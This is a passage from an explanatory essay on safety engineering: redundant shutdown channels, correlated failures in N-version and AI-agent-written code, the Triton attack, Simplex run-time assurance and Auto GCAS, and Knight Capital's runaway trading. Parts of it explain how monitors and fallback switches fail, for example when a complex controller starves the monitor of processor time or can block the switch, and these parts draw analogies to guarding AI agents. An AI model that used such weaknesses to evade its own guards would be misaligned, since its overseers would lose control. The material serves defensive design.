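- Two channels with common causes: *βλT* / 2 + ((1 − *β*)*λT*)² / 3 = 0.00044 + 0.00009 = 0.00053, or about 0.05%

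The rare shared failures now account for more than four-fifths of the total. To see what that means for the heater, suppose it loses flow once every ten years:

| Arrangement (any channel can trip) | Trip fails on demand | Average time between losses of flow with no trip |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.88% | 1,100 years |
| Two, fully independent | 0.010% | 98,000 years |
| Two, 5% common-cause | 0.053% | 19,000 years |
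| Three, 5% common-cause | 0.044% | 23,000 years |
| Two, 2.5% common-cause | 0.032% | 32,000 years |

Adding a third channel helps less than halving the proportion of failures that come from causes shared by the first two. Once a system has some redundancy, money is usually better spent on making the channels more independent by using different makes of sensor, separate cable routes and different technicians.

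Changing the test dates costs less still. If the plant tests one channel in January and the other in July, a fault in both can go undetected for at most six months. As long as whoever finds it also checks the other channel, the shared term halves and the total falls from 0.053% to about 0.028%.

The same method can be applied to the shared flow meter. If the meter sticks at a high reading at the same rate, 2 times per million hours, it leaves the heater without flow and without a trip about once every 57 years. With a separate meter, even a single-channel trip would leave the heater unprotected only once in 1,100 years. When the shared meter fails, it causes the emergency and disables the trip at the same moment, so the plant gets no warning and no time between losing its protection and needing it.

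It also gives a rough answer to the argument about integrated diagnostics. Suppose better diagnostics halve the undetected failures in two safety channels, but the shared equipment doubles the common-cause fraction to 10%. The trip then fails on demand about 0.046% of the time instead of 0.053%, which is a very small gain. This estimate leaves out any shared fault that also upsets the process, and such a fault could easily outweigh the gain.

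These results depend heavily on *β*, which no plant can measure for itself because, at the rates above, a pair of channels would suffer a common-cause failure only about once in 1,100 years. Engineers have to estimate *β* from checklists and industry-wide data, so 0.053% looks more exact than it is. The estimate is still better than leaving common-cause failures out. The first edition of the standard, from IEC (2003), already required the calculation to include them, along with the interval between tests.

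### Two votes out of three

Two channels present the same choice as the two braking systems in Uber's car. If either can act alone, spurious trips increase, and if both must agree, one failure can block a needed trip. Spurious trips matter because restarting a plant costs money and can be dangerous. Operators who see too many spurious trips may also look for ways to bypass the system.

Many plants use three channels and trip when any two signal a dangerous condition, so a false alarm in one channel doesn't stop the plant and a silent failure in one doesn't block a trip.

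For a comparison, suppose that each channel gives a false trip signal once every ten years, that technicians repair it within a day, and that 5% of false signals, like 5% of dangerous failures, hit all the channels together:

| Votes needed to trip | Trip fails on demand | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 0.88% | One in 10 years |
| One of two | 0.05% | One in 5 years |
| Two of two | 1.7% | One in 200 years |
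| Two of three | 0.07% | One in 200 years |

Two-out-of-three voting is slightly less likely to trip when needed than one-out-of-two, because there are three pairs of channels whose failure would block the trip. But it cuts spurious trips by a factor of about forty. Common-cause failures limit this improvement too. Without them, the three-channel system would have a spurious trip about once in 6,000 years.

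### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

The formulas cover hardware that wears out or breaks at random. A programming error is different because every channel that runs the program has it from the first day. Three computers with the same bug will all give the same wrong answer, so voting among them won't catch the error.

In the late 1970s, researchers proposed *N-version programming* as a remedy. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a vote decides the output. If the programs fail independently, voting should help as much as it does with independent hardware.

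In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a version of the same program without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, using fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given size.

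Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million more and compared the results with those of a reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

If the programs fail independently with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₂₇, the chance that at least two fail on the same test is

1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁

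where *P*₀ is the chance that none fails, found by multiplying together all the (1 − *p*) terms, and *P*₁ is the chance that exactly one fails. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) works this out as 127 tests in the million. The researchers observed 1,255. In two of those tests, eight programs failed together. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

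Shared teaching can't explain the common faults either, because all those the researchers had found by then occurred in programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. In a questionnaire, the students gave very similar answers about which parts of the problem had been hardest.

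Two programs can fail on the same input even when their mistakes are different. In their later reply to critics, the researchers explained that some coinciding failures came from faults in unrelated parts of the programs. Some inputs are harder to handle, and different programmers get them wrong in different ways.

### The argument over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had not tested the method properly. They called the programming process casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small to allow much variety. They argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They cited their own experiment with six programs, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

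Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs, far less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published figures. Counting identical faults also doesn't test independence, which concerns whether programs fail on the same input. The six-program study had not tested that. A NASA-led project with 20 programs from four universities did, and it rejected independence too. One of the critics took part in that project, and its method resembled UCLA's.

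Another objection was that the experiment counted a failure whenever most of the programs were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. A voter could detect such a disagreement and stop. Swedish railways used two programs this way, turning the signals red when the outputs did not match. The objection has some merit for a system with a safe state, but less for a simple trip, where the answer is yes or no and two programs that get it wrong necessarily agree.

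The critics seem right that the study covers one small problem, and the researchers said so themselves. But nobody in the dispute produced data that supported independence. Voting still helped, and the researchers never concluded that it was useless. In their data, a single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and a majority of three failed on 0.004%, an improvement of about 18 times. Based on the individual failure rates, the improvement would have been more than 600 times if the programs had failed independently. The plant formula gives roughly the observed improvement with a *β* of 6%.

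Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for the most demanding systems, testing cannot show that a particular set of programs is independent enough. A system that meets a target of one failure in a billion hours would run for an average of about 114,000 years before failing once. Designers would have to rely on their own judgement that the programs are independent enough, and the experiments give little reason to trust that judgement.

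AI coding tools have revived the idea by making extra programs easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to AI agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

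The most common mistake was computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Programs written by different agents in different languages made this mistake. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three, and more than two-thirds of the possible groups had no failures. The rest mostly failed on the same 419 inputs. These figures are roughly what one would expect if 18 of the 48 programs had the same flaw, because a random group of three would then include at least two of them 31% of the time.

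*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved without error from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independence would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the gain was less than 30% of what it could have been. Using different models helped much more than changing the language or the prompt. A second copy of an AI agent's model is therefore a weak guard for that agent.

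### Triton: a fault that somebody designed

Common-cause calculations don't account for deliberate attacks. In 2017, intruders tried to disable the safety system of a petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia using malware now known as Triton. E&E News' *The inside story of the world's most dangerous malware* (2019) identifies the site as Petro Rabigh, on the Red Sea coast.

The intruders gained remote access to the workstation that engineers used to program the plant's Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric. From there they tried to replace the controllers' software. According to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), a check on the controllers' code failed, and the safety system shut down the process. On the evening of 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems took part of the complex offline while engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong on their screens. The investigation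 that followed uncovered the malware.

The intruders probably did not mean to stop the plant. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems* points out that they could have caused a shutdown more easily through the control system. They more likely wanted to remove the plant's ability to shut down safely, so that a later attack on the process could do physical damage. The security company FireEye, quoted by Security Affairs, judged with moderate confidence that the attackers were developing the ability to cause such damage when they accidentally tripped the plant.

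The safety system had its own controllers, but that did not help much once an intruder could reach the workstation that programmed them. The workstation was not separated from the outside network or from the running controllers. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 already noted that a plant might need to disconnect its programming panels during normal operation. Without a permanent connection to the controllers, an intruder on the workstation would have had to wait for an engineer to make one. The 61508 Association warns that security risks grow as the two systems become more integrated, and that sharing a programming workstation makes it harder to keep them in separate network zones. The same weakness appears when an AI agent and its guard share accounts or a network.

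The controllers' fail-safe design still worked. When the check on their code failed, they stopped by default instead of running software they could not verify. Relying on that again would be a mistake, because an error in the attack helped save the plant. Malware that passed the check could have left controllers that appeared healthy but never tripped. A yearly test might have exposed them, but only if the malware did not detect the test.

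In that case the plant would have had to rely on equipment that runs no software the intruders could change. Mechanical relief valves open under pressure alone. A manual stop wired directly to the shutdown valves also works whatever the safety computer is running, much as the Therac-20's circuits blocked the beam when its program had set it up wrongly. But someone has to realise that the stop is needed, and on that August evening the engineers saw nothing on their screens to suggest it was.

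An unexplained trip can be the only visible sign that something is wrong with a safety system. One of the Triconex controllers had already shut down in June, two months earlier, according to the podcast Darknet Diaries. The Chicago clinic's blown fuses had looked like a nuisance too. A plant that treats every spurious trip as a nuisance and simply resets the system will sometimes lose evidence of a real problem.

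Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON* reports that FireEye later found the same group inside a second critical facility. The rules have changed slowly since. IEC (2026) still sells the 2016 edition of IEC 61511-1, with a 2017 amendment, as the current one. That edition requires the safety system to withstand the security risks the company has identified, but leaves most of the detail to other standards.

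Voting on a third edition of IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, closed on 13 November 2026. According to IEC (2026), its first part adds requirements on how independent the people who check a safety system must be, and clarifies how it treats artificial intelligence. Its binding requirements on security cover only the analysis of hazards and risks, so designers still need a separate family of security standards for protection against deliberate attack.

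IEC 61511 limits the use of AI in the shutdown path. The standard grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4 by how much they must reduce risk. At level 2, a company may use a general-purpose industrial controller based on its record elsewhere, but only after a formal assessment has shown, among other things, that it uses neither artificial intelligence nor "dynamic reconfiguration". That condition was already in the 2003 edition. It still allows a plant to use AI to run the process, as long as engineers can examine and test the shutdown controller's behaviour in advance.

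## Aircraft: switching from a complex controller to a simple one

Nobody can safely switch off an aircraft's flight controls in mid-air, so the shutdown path must transfer control from a faulty controller to another while there is still time to recover.

The best-known way to do this is the *Simplex architecture*. According to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, the term dates from 1998, and the computer scientist Lui Sha used the design for aircraft in 2001. It has three parts:

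- A complex controller normally runs the system. It performs well, but nobody has proved it safe.
- A simple controller performs less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe.
- A decision module checks the system at short intervals and switches to the simple controller before recovery becomes impossible.

As Butler and Finelli argued, testing can't show that complex software fails less than once in a billion hours, the limit that commercial aviation sets for the most serious failures. With Simplex, engineers need strict proof only for the simple controller and the decision module, so they can change the complex controller without redoing the proof.

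*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one if they allow it only to rearrange the items and then run a quick check that its output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead.

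Flight commands are harder to check, because often nobody can say whether a command is correct. Sha proposes checking whether the aircraft could still recover after carrying out the command. The decision module rejects a command that might make recovery impossible and lets any other command through, even a poor one.

His real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software was new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the older control laws can handle.

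### The last moment to switch

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it breaks no safety limit. A state is *recoverable* if it is admissible and the simple controller, starting from there, can keep every later state admissible. These states form the *recoverable set*. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. The car hasn't hit anything, so its state is admissible, but it isn't recoverable because no brakes can stop the car in time.

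Let *d* be the distance to the wall, *v* the car's speed and *b* its braking deceleration. The car is recoverable if it has room to stop:

*d* ≥ *v*² / (2*b*)

The decision module can't wait until the car reaches this limit, because it checks only once every *T* seconds. Between checks, the complex controller might accelerate towards the wall at its maximum rate, *a*. The module should therefore leave the complex controller in charge only if the car would still be recoverable after one more interval of this:

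*d* ≥ *vT* + *aT*²/2 + (*v* + *aT*)² / (2*b*)

Take a vehicle that is moving at 10 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s² and can accelerate at 3 m/s², with a check every 0.1 seconds:

- Distance covered before the next check: 10 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1² / 2 = 1.015 metres
- Speed at the next check: 10 + 3 × 0.1 = 10.3 m/s
- Braking distance from that speed: 10.3² / 10 = 10.609 metres
- Total: 11.624 metres

The module must therefore switch while at least 11.6 metres remain. If 11.7 metres remain at a check, the complex controller can carry on, because at least 10.685 metres will remain at the next check and the vehicle will need no more than 10.609 to stop. If less than 11.624 metres remain, the module brakes at once. The vehicle never reaches the wall, because at each check the module either brakes while the vehicle can still stop in time or confirms that it will still be able to at the next check.

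The guarantee holds only if the numbers are right. The table assumes that the module uses the 11.624-metre threshold, that the vehicle is exactly at that threshold when a check occurs, and that the complex controller then accelerates as hard as it can.

| What differs from the design | Threshold that would have been safe | Speed on reaching the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.6 metres | Stops just short |
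| The distance sensor reads 1 metre too long | 12.6 metres | 3.2 m/s |
| The module misses one check, so 0.2 seconds pass | 13.3 metres | 4.1 m/s |
| The brakes achieve 4 m/s² instead of 5 | 14.3 metres | 4.6 m/s |
| Checks come every 0.5 seconds | 18.6 metres | 8.4 m/s |

A slow check is safe if the designer has allowed for it. With a check every 0.5 seconds and a threshold of 18.6 metres, the vehicle still stops in time, but the complex controller has to give up control much earlier. If the check runs more slowly than the designer assumed, the vehicle may not stop in time.

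### What the proof takes for granted

The sensor error in the table is fairly harmless compared with a deliberate one. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) examines whether a decision module for learned controllers in mobile phone networks can evaluate its switching condition when someone has corrupted the measurements. A safe command may still exist, but the module can't use it if it can't detect the need for it. If both controllers and the decision module rely on the same sensor, a bad reading is a common-cause failure, as with the heater's shared flow meter.

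The proof also assumes a sound model of the vehicle. Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on a model become invalid when the real system differs significantly from it. A designer who knows that the brakes achieve between 4 and 5 m/s² can calculate with 4, which makes the threshold 14.3 metres in all conditions, even on the many days when the road is dry.

The complex controller's commands must reach the brakes or control surfaces only through the switch, and the controller must not be able to set the switch. Uber's car failed this condition because engaging the automated driver turned off Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

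The remaining assumption is that the simple controller and the decision module have processor time and memory that the complex controller can't use up or overwrite. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if both of them run in every control cycle, and that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system crash stops the decision module, the protection is lost. In the braking example, the complex controller can cause the missed check in the table by monopolising the processor for a tenth of a second, without ever issuing a dangerous command.

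*S3A* (2012) describes a stronger version called System-Level Simplex, which moves the simple controller and the decision module to a separate chip. A cheaper option is to run everything on one computer under a *hypervisor*, software that gives each part its own share of the processor and memory. This protects against a program that is badly written or tries to use too much processor time or memory, but Kopetz would still count the whole chip as one fault containment region.

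### An F-16 that pulls itself up

The best-documented system of this kind guards against failures by a human pilot. Griffin, Turner and colleagues report in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (2012) that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounted for a quarter of the US Air Force's fighter losses over forty years. Cockpit warnings had not solved the problem. They had to sound early to give the pilot time to react, so they often sounded unnecessarily and pilots learned to ignore them. A pilot who had passed out couldn't respond to them.

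The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes over the aircraft instead. It repeats these steps throughout the flight:

1. It uses the navigation system to place the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. It scans an area of the map ahead of the aircraft, usually in the shape of a fan. In a turn the fan bends into the turn, and in a steep dive the area becomes an octagon, because the aircraft could pull out in any direction.
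3. It divides that area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each, which gives a simple profile of the ground.
4. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The recovery is always the same: roll until the wings are level, then pull up at 5 g.
5. If the predicted path touches the profile, the system carries out the recovery. It returns control once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

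The fourth step makes this a Simplex design. The system checks whether the standard recovery would still work, not whether the aircraft is heading for the ground, since fighter pilots often fly towards the ground on purpose. The braking vehicle uses the same test, but here the computer works out the recoverable set during flight by simulating the escape.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed "two recover" three times. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

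Griffin and colleagues explain that the software commanding the recovery needs the most reliable hardware, so it runs in the flight control computer, which has several redundant channels. The map and the predictions can run on ordinary equipment without a backup, as long as monitors in the flight control system check that it is working before allowing a recovery. Older F-16s had analogue flight control computers with no software to modify, so the engineers put digital processors in spare slots and left the original circuits unchanged. In both versions, the recovery command passes through the control laws that keep the aircraft stable, so Auto GCAS can recover an aircraft when the pilot doesn't, but it can't do much if those control laws fail.

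### Why preventing a crash comes last

The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, and when two of them conflict the earlier one wins:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not cause an accident.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must not stop the pilot from carrying out the mission.
3. **Prevent collisions.** It must keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

The system stays inactive if preventing a collision might harm the aircraft or interfere with the mission. It doesn't act during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

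The collision avoidance system puts avoiding collisions last among its priorities. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS introduction* explains that pilots switch off a system that keeps interfering, and then it protects nobody. One pilot told researchers during development that a single false "fly-up" would probably be enough to get the system switched off. Suppose a cautious version would prevent every crash while it was on, but pilots disliked it and flew with it off a tenth of the time. It would prevent 90% of crashes. A version that acted later and missed 2% of crashes, but that pilots always left on, would prevent 98%.

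To find out how late an automatic recovery should begin, researchers in a 1995 study had pilots fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers then measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before the aircraft scraped the ground. They settled on 1.5 seconds. If an automatic recovery began with less time than that left, they did not count it as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In the student's dive, which averaged more than 900 feet per second, 1.5 seconds corresponded to about 1,350 feet of altitude.

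Uber's one-second delay was the same however close the hazard was, whereas Auto GCAS waits only as long as its recovery will still work.

Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose smaller safety margins for low flying, or turn the system off. This breaks the rule that the complex controller must not be able to block the switch to the simple one. The exception is reasonable for human pilots because those who most need the system are unconscious, disoriented or looking elsewhere, and are unlikely to turn it off. A software pilot with the same permission could override the system for any reason, including a bug.

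### The record so far

The US Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014 (*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*). EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* gives a higher count of 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The pilot of one of the F-22s became disoriented while flying by instruments in Alaska in June 2020, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*. The F-35 has carried the system since 2019.

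Each of these saves is convincing, since an aircraft diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot has few other ways to avoid a crash. But a count of saves doesn't give a success rate, because it leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent and the times it pulled up unnecessarily.

The development tests come closer. Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, reports 1,670 automatic fly-ups on 103 flights without a failure. If those tests were typical of the situations that arise in service, the failure rate would be below about 0.2% per fly-up with 95% confidence. But pilots in service meet situations that the testers didn't choose. After the 2016 rescue, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the squadron that had tested Auto GCAS was still testing fixes for problems found in the field.

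Estimates of how many crashes it can prevent also come from its developers. AFRL estimates that it could prevent 98% of F-16 deaths caused by flying into the ground. Griffin and colleagues say the tested version would have prevented every such F-16 accident on record in which the landing gear was up. The landing gear condition matters because the system is designed not to act during a landing.

### ASTM F3269

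Engineers call the wider family of designs *run-time assurance* because these designs check a system's safety while it runs. Aviation regulators traditionally want evidence beforehand that each piece of software and hardware is safe enough for its job. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) provides an alternative for functions that lack such evidence. Examples include machine learning and car components whose source code is unavailable. The standard is meant mainly for unmanned aircraft. ASTM published the first edition in 2017 and lists the 2021 edition as active.

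F3269 keeps Simplex's parts but renames them and adds an *input manager*, which checks data before the other parts use it. The standard sets two limits. Crossing the inner one, the *trigger threshold*, starts a recovery, and crossing the outer one means the protection has failed. In the braking example, the threshold is 11.6 metres and the outer limit is the wall. The designer has to account for every delay from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

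The standard's most useful idea is probably *coverage*. A designer lists the conditions in which some monitor can detect trouble, and the conditions in which some recovery function can deal with it. The complex function may run only where the two overlap:

coverage = (conditions where a monitor works) ∩ (conditions where a recovery works)

Suppose the vehicle's distance sensor works only in clear air, and engineers have tested its brakes only on dry roads. Then the complex controller may drive only on clear, dry days. The vehicle is not allowed to use it on a wet road, the condition that broke the guarantee earlier.

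According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If a faulty autopilot could crash the aircraft, all three must meet the highest level. The developer saves effort because the autopilot itself doesn't have to meet that level and can be changed after certification with less new paperwork.

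F3269 is vaguer about physical separation. Only the safety monitor may control the switch, and the designer must detect failures in the protective parts. But the standard only recommends partitioning, leaves hardware and software integration outside its scope, and lets designers spread the functions across modules "as desired". A design that runs the monitor and the complex function on the same processor could apparently comply. Other aviation standards would probably require strong separation for the most dangerous functions, but a developer who read only F3269 could overlook the risk of sharing a processor.

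Two examples from Nagarajan and colleagues show that the right fallback depends heavily on the aircraft. In a small plane with an autopilot that learns in flight, a conventional recovery function takes over if the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, and the human pilot is the second backup. The German Aerospace Center's design for an unmanned cargo aircraft instead ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, before it can reach a populated one. Ending the flight can work almost like an off switch here because nobody is on board and the land below is empty.

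### Learned controllers on a leash

This design suits neural networks because engineers can rarely prove much about them, and the guarantee doesn't depend on what is inside the complex controller. *Learning When to Act* (2026) is a recent example in which the controller learned by trial and error. At each step it chooses a command and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits reduce communication.

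A controller that sets its own checking interval sounds dangerous, given what one missed check did to the braking vehicle. The design deals with this by using the chosen interval, *τ*, in its prediction of the quantity it has to limit, an angle *q*:

predicted *q* = *q* + *τ* × (rate of change of *q*) + ½*τ*² × (acceleration of *q*)

This has the same form as the distance the vehicle covers before its next check. If the predicted angle passes a threshold, a conventional backup controller takes over and the interval drops to its minimum. The threshold is below the angle at which the backup would need all the available force. For example, if the backup applies 2 newtons per degree and the motor can supply 20 newtons, the backup reaches the motor's limit at 10 degrees, so the threshold must be below 10 degrees.

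The accompanying proof uses a simplified, linear model of the system and assumes that commands stay within the motor's limits. It supports the design but doesn't guarantee how a real machine will behave.

*GURU* (2026) extends the pattern from single control loops to whole hierarchies. Learned agents propose actions for engineering and operating critical systems, a rules engine serves as the decision module, and validated tools such as orbit calculators or collision avoidance algorithms are the fallback. The recoverable set is harder to write down for decisions higher up the hierarchy. Engineering plans, for example, have no equivalent of the formula for a vehicle's stopping distance.

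*GURU* cites guidance on learned components from the European and US aviation agencies. SAE and EUROCAE were still developing a joint industry standard in November 2026.

### Does the simple controller hold the complex one back?

A common complaint about Simplex is that it limits the complex controller to states from which the simple one can recover. If the simple controller is weak, this recoverable set is small, and an excellent complex controller is often kept from manoeuvres it could have handled. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) accepts that the fallback may sacrifice performance for safety.

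The braking example supports the complaint and suggests where to spend money. Checking ten times as often, every 0.01 seconds, reduces the threshold from 11.6 metres to 10.2. Improving the brakes from 5 to 8 m/s² instead reduces it to 7.6. Improving the complex controller doesn't reduce it at all, because the module's threshold already allows for the worst that controller could do.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback need not offer the same functions as the complex controller. Auto GCAS, for example, can't fly a mission. It performs only one manoeuvre, but that manoeuvre gets F-16 pilots out of most trouble, so they fly with few restrictions.

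Some performance is also lost because engineers often can't calculate the full recoverable set in advance, so they use a smaller region that they can prove safe. *Real time reachability for verified simplex design* instead calculates which states the system could reach during operation. For an inverted pendulum, this more than doubled the region in which the complex controller could run, and the calculation was fast enough for small embedded processors. Designers can also provide several fallbacks, so that a state is recoverable if any one of them works. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) deals with such designs.

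Another way to lose less performance is to replace the hard switch with a filter. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that change the complex controller's command only as much as safety requires. At 10 m/s, with a check every 0.1 seconds, the vehicle's limits would be:

| Distance to the wall | Command the filter allows |
|---|---|
| 11.6 metres | Accelerate at up to 2.9 m/s² |
| 11.3 metres | Accelerate at up to 1.5 m/s² |
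| 11.0 metres | Hold speed |
| 10.6 metres | Brake at 2.0 m/s² or harder |
| 10.0 metres | Brake at the full 5 m/s² |

A switch that assumed the worst would apply full braking in every row. The filter gives a smoother ride and leaves less of the road unused, but it usually has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, which puts more complicated software into the part of the system that has to be trustworthy.

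A system that makes a hard switch to the simple controller also needs a rule for when to switch back. If it switches back as soon as the aircraft is safe, a faulty complex controller may return the aircraft straight to the threshold, causing the two controllers to alternate rapidly. Auto GCAS can return control quickly because most pilots recover. When software has a persistent fault, it is safer to leave the simple controller in charge until a person resets the system, as process plants do after a trip.

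Hobbs and colleagues favour run-time assurance, but when a simple controller can do the whole job, they recommend flying with that controller alone, because a second controller and a switch add cost, more parts that can fail and more places for an attacker to get in.

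## Automated trading: stops held by the broker and the exchange

An automated trader is easier to stop from outside than an aircraft, because every order has to pass through a broker and an exchange, and either can refuse it. A firm that acts as its own broker has to build its own system for refusing orders. Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had not built one for the program that sent its orders to the market. On 1 August 2012 that program traded out of control for about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

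### A flag with two meanings

Knight's order router received "parent" orders from the firm's other systems and filled each one by sending smaller "child" orders to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator that Knight settled without admitting or denying its findings, traces the failure back nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
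2. Power Peg had a counter that ended the child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.
4. In late July a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work.
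5. On 1 August seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because its counter no longer worked.

The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and short positions of about $3.15 billion in other stocks.

The counter was a stop inside the strategy loop, and an edit elsewhere in the program had disabled it seven years before it was needed. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were full but did not pass this to the router. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system also sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

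### The repair that spread the fault

Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, a natural step when trouble starts on the day of a release. But those servers still held the Power Peg code, and orders were arriving with the flag set, so Power Peg ran there as well. If the router spread its orders evenly, the share reaching the faulty code could have risen from one in eight to all of them.

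A repair works only if the diagnosis is right. Disconnecting the router from the market would have worked whichever piece of code was causing the problem, but Knight had no procedure specifying when staff should do that.

Knight already had a limit that could have stopped the trading, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The $2 million limit applied to the "33 Account", which held trades that Knight's systems could not match to an open customer order. The surplus trades piled up there, and senior staff noticed the position growing when the market opened. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

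Knight's unwanted positions, bought and sold together, reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. The account would therefore have passed its limit in roughly one second. The table estimates what an automatic block would have saved, assuming that the positions grew steadily and that each dollar of position lost as much as it did in the end:

| Time until orders stop | Unwanted positions | Estimated loss |
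|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | $25 million | $1.7 million |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes, as happened | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The loss figures in the early rows are probably too high, because smaller positions are easier to sell without moving the price. Even a slow automatic stop would have prevented most of the loss.

The SEC also criticizes Knight for not comparing the orders that left the router with those that went in. Such a check could have caught the fault sooner than a limit on the account, since it would not have depended on trades coming back from the market. Knight had checks in the systems that fed the router, but the 212 orders were ordinary at that point. The router had a price cap, but it did not apply to orders like these, which arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction.

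### Four places for a stop

A stop for a trading program can sit in the program itself, in a separate risk process at the same firm, at the broker, or at the exchange. A stop further from the program depends on less of the firm's equipment but has less information to work with.

| Where the stop sits | What must still work | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trading program | The program itself | Errors in the program's own records |
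| Separate risk process | That process and its means of blocking orders | Orders that take another route to the market |
| Broker | The broker's systems | Trades made through other brokers |
| Exchange | The exchange's systems | Trades on other exchanges |

Knight sent its runaway orders to several trading venues, so no single exchange could have added up the whole position. An exchange also can't easily tell a mistaken order from a large one that the firm intended. Limits set by a broker or exchange therefore usually have to be looser, and a firm still needs a tighter limit of its own. But a trading program can't undo an outside stop, such as a broker's block on its login, just as an AI agent can't use revoked credentials.

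### Who may change the limit

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and the rule had applied to Knight for about a year before the failure. It requires brokers with market access to have controls that prevent erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders above preset credit or capital limits. Under *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010), the broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these safeguards, with limited exceptions, so a customer who trades through the broker can't raise its own limits.

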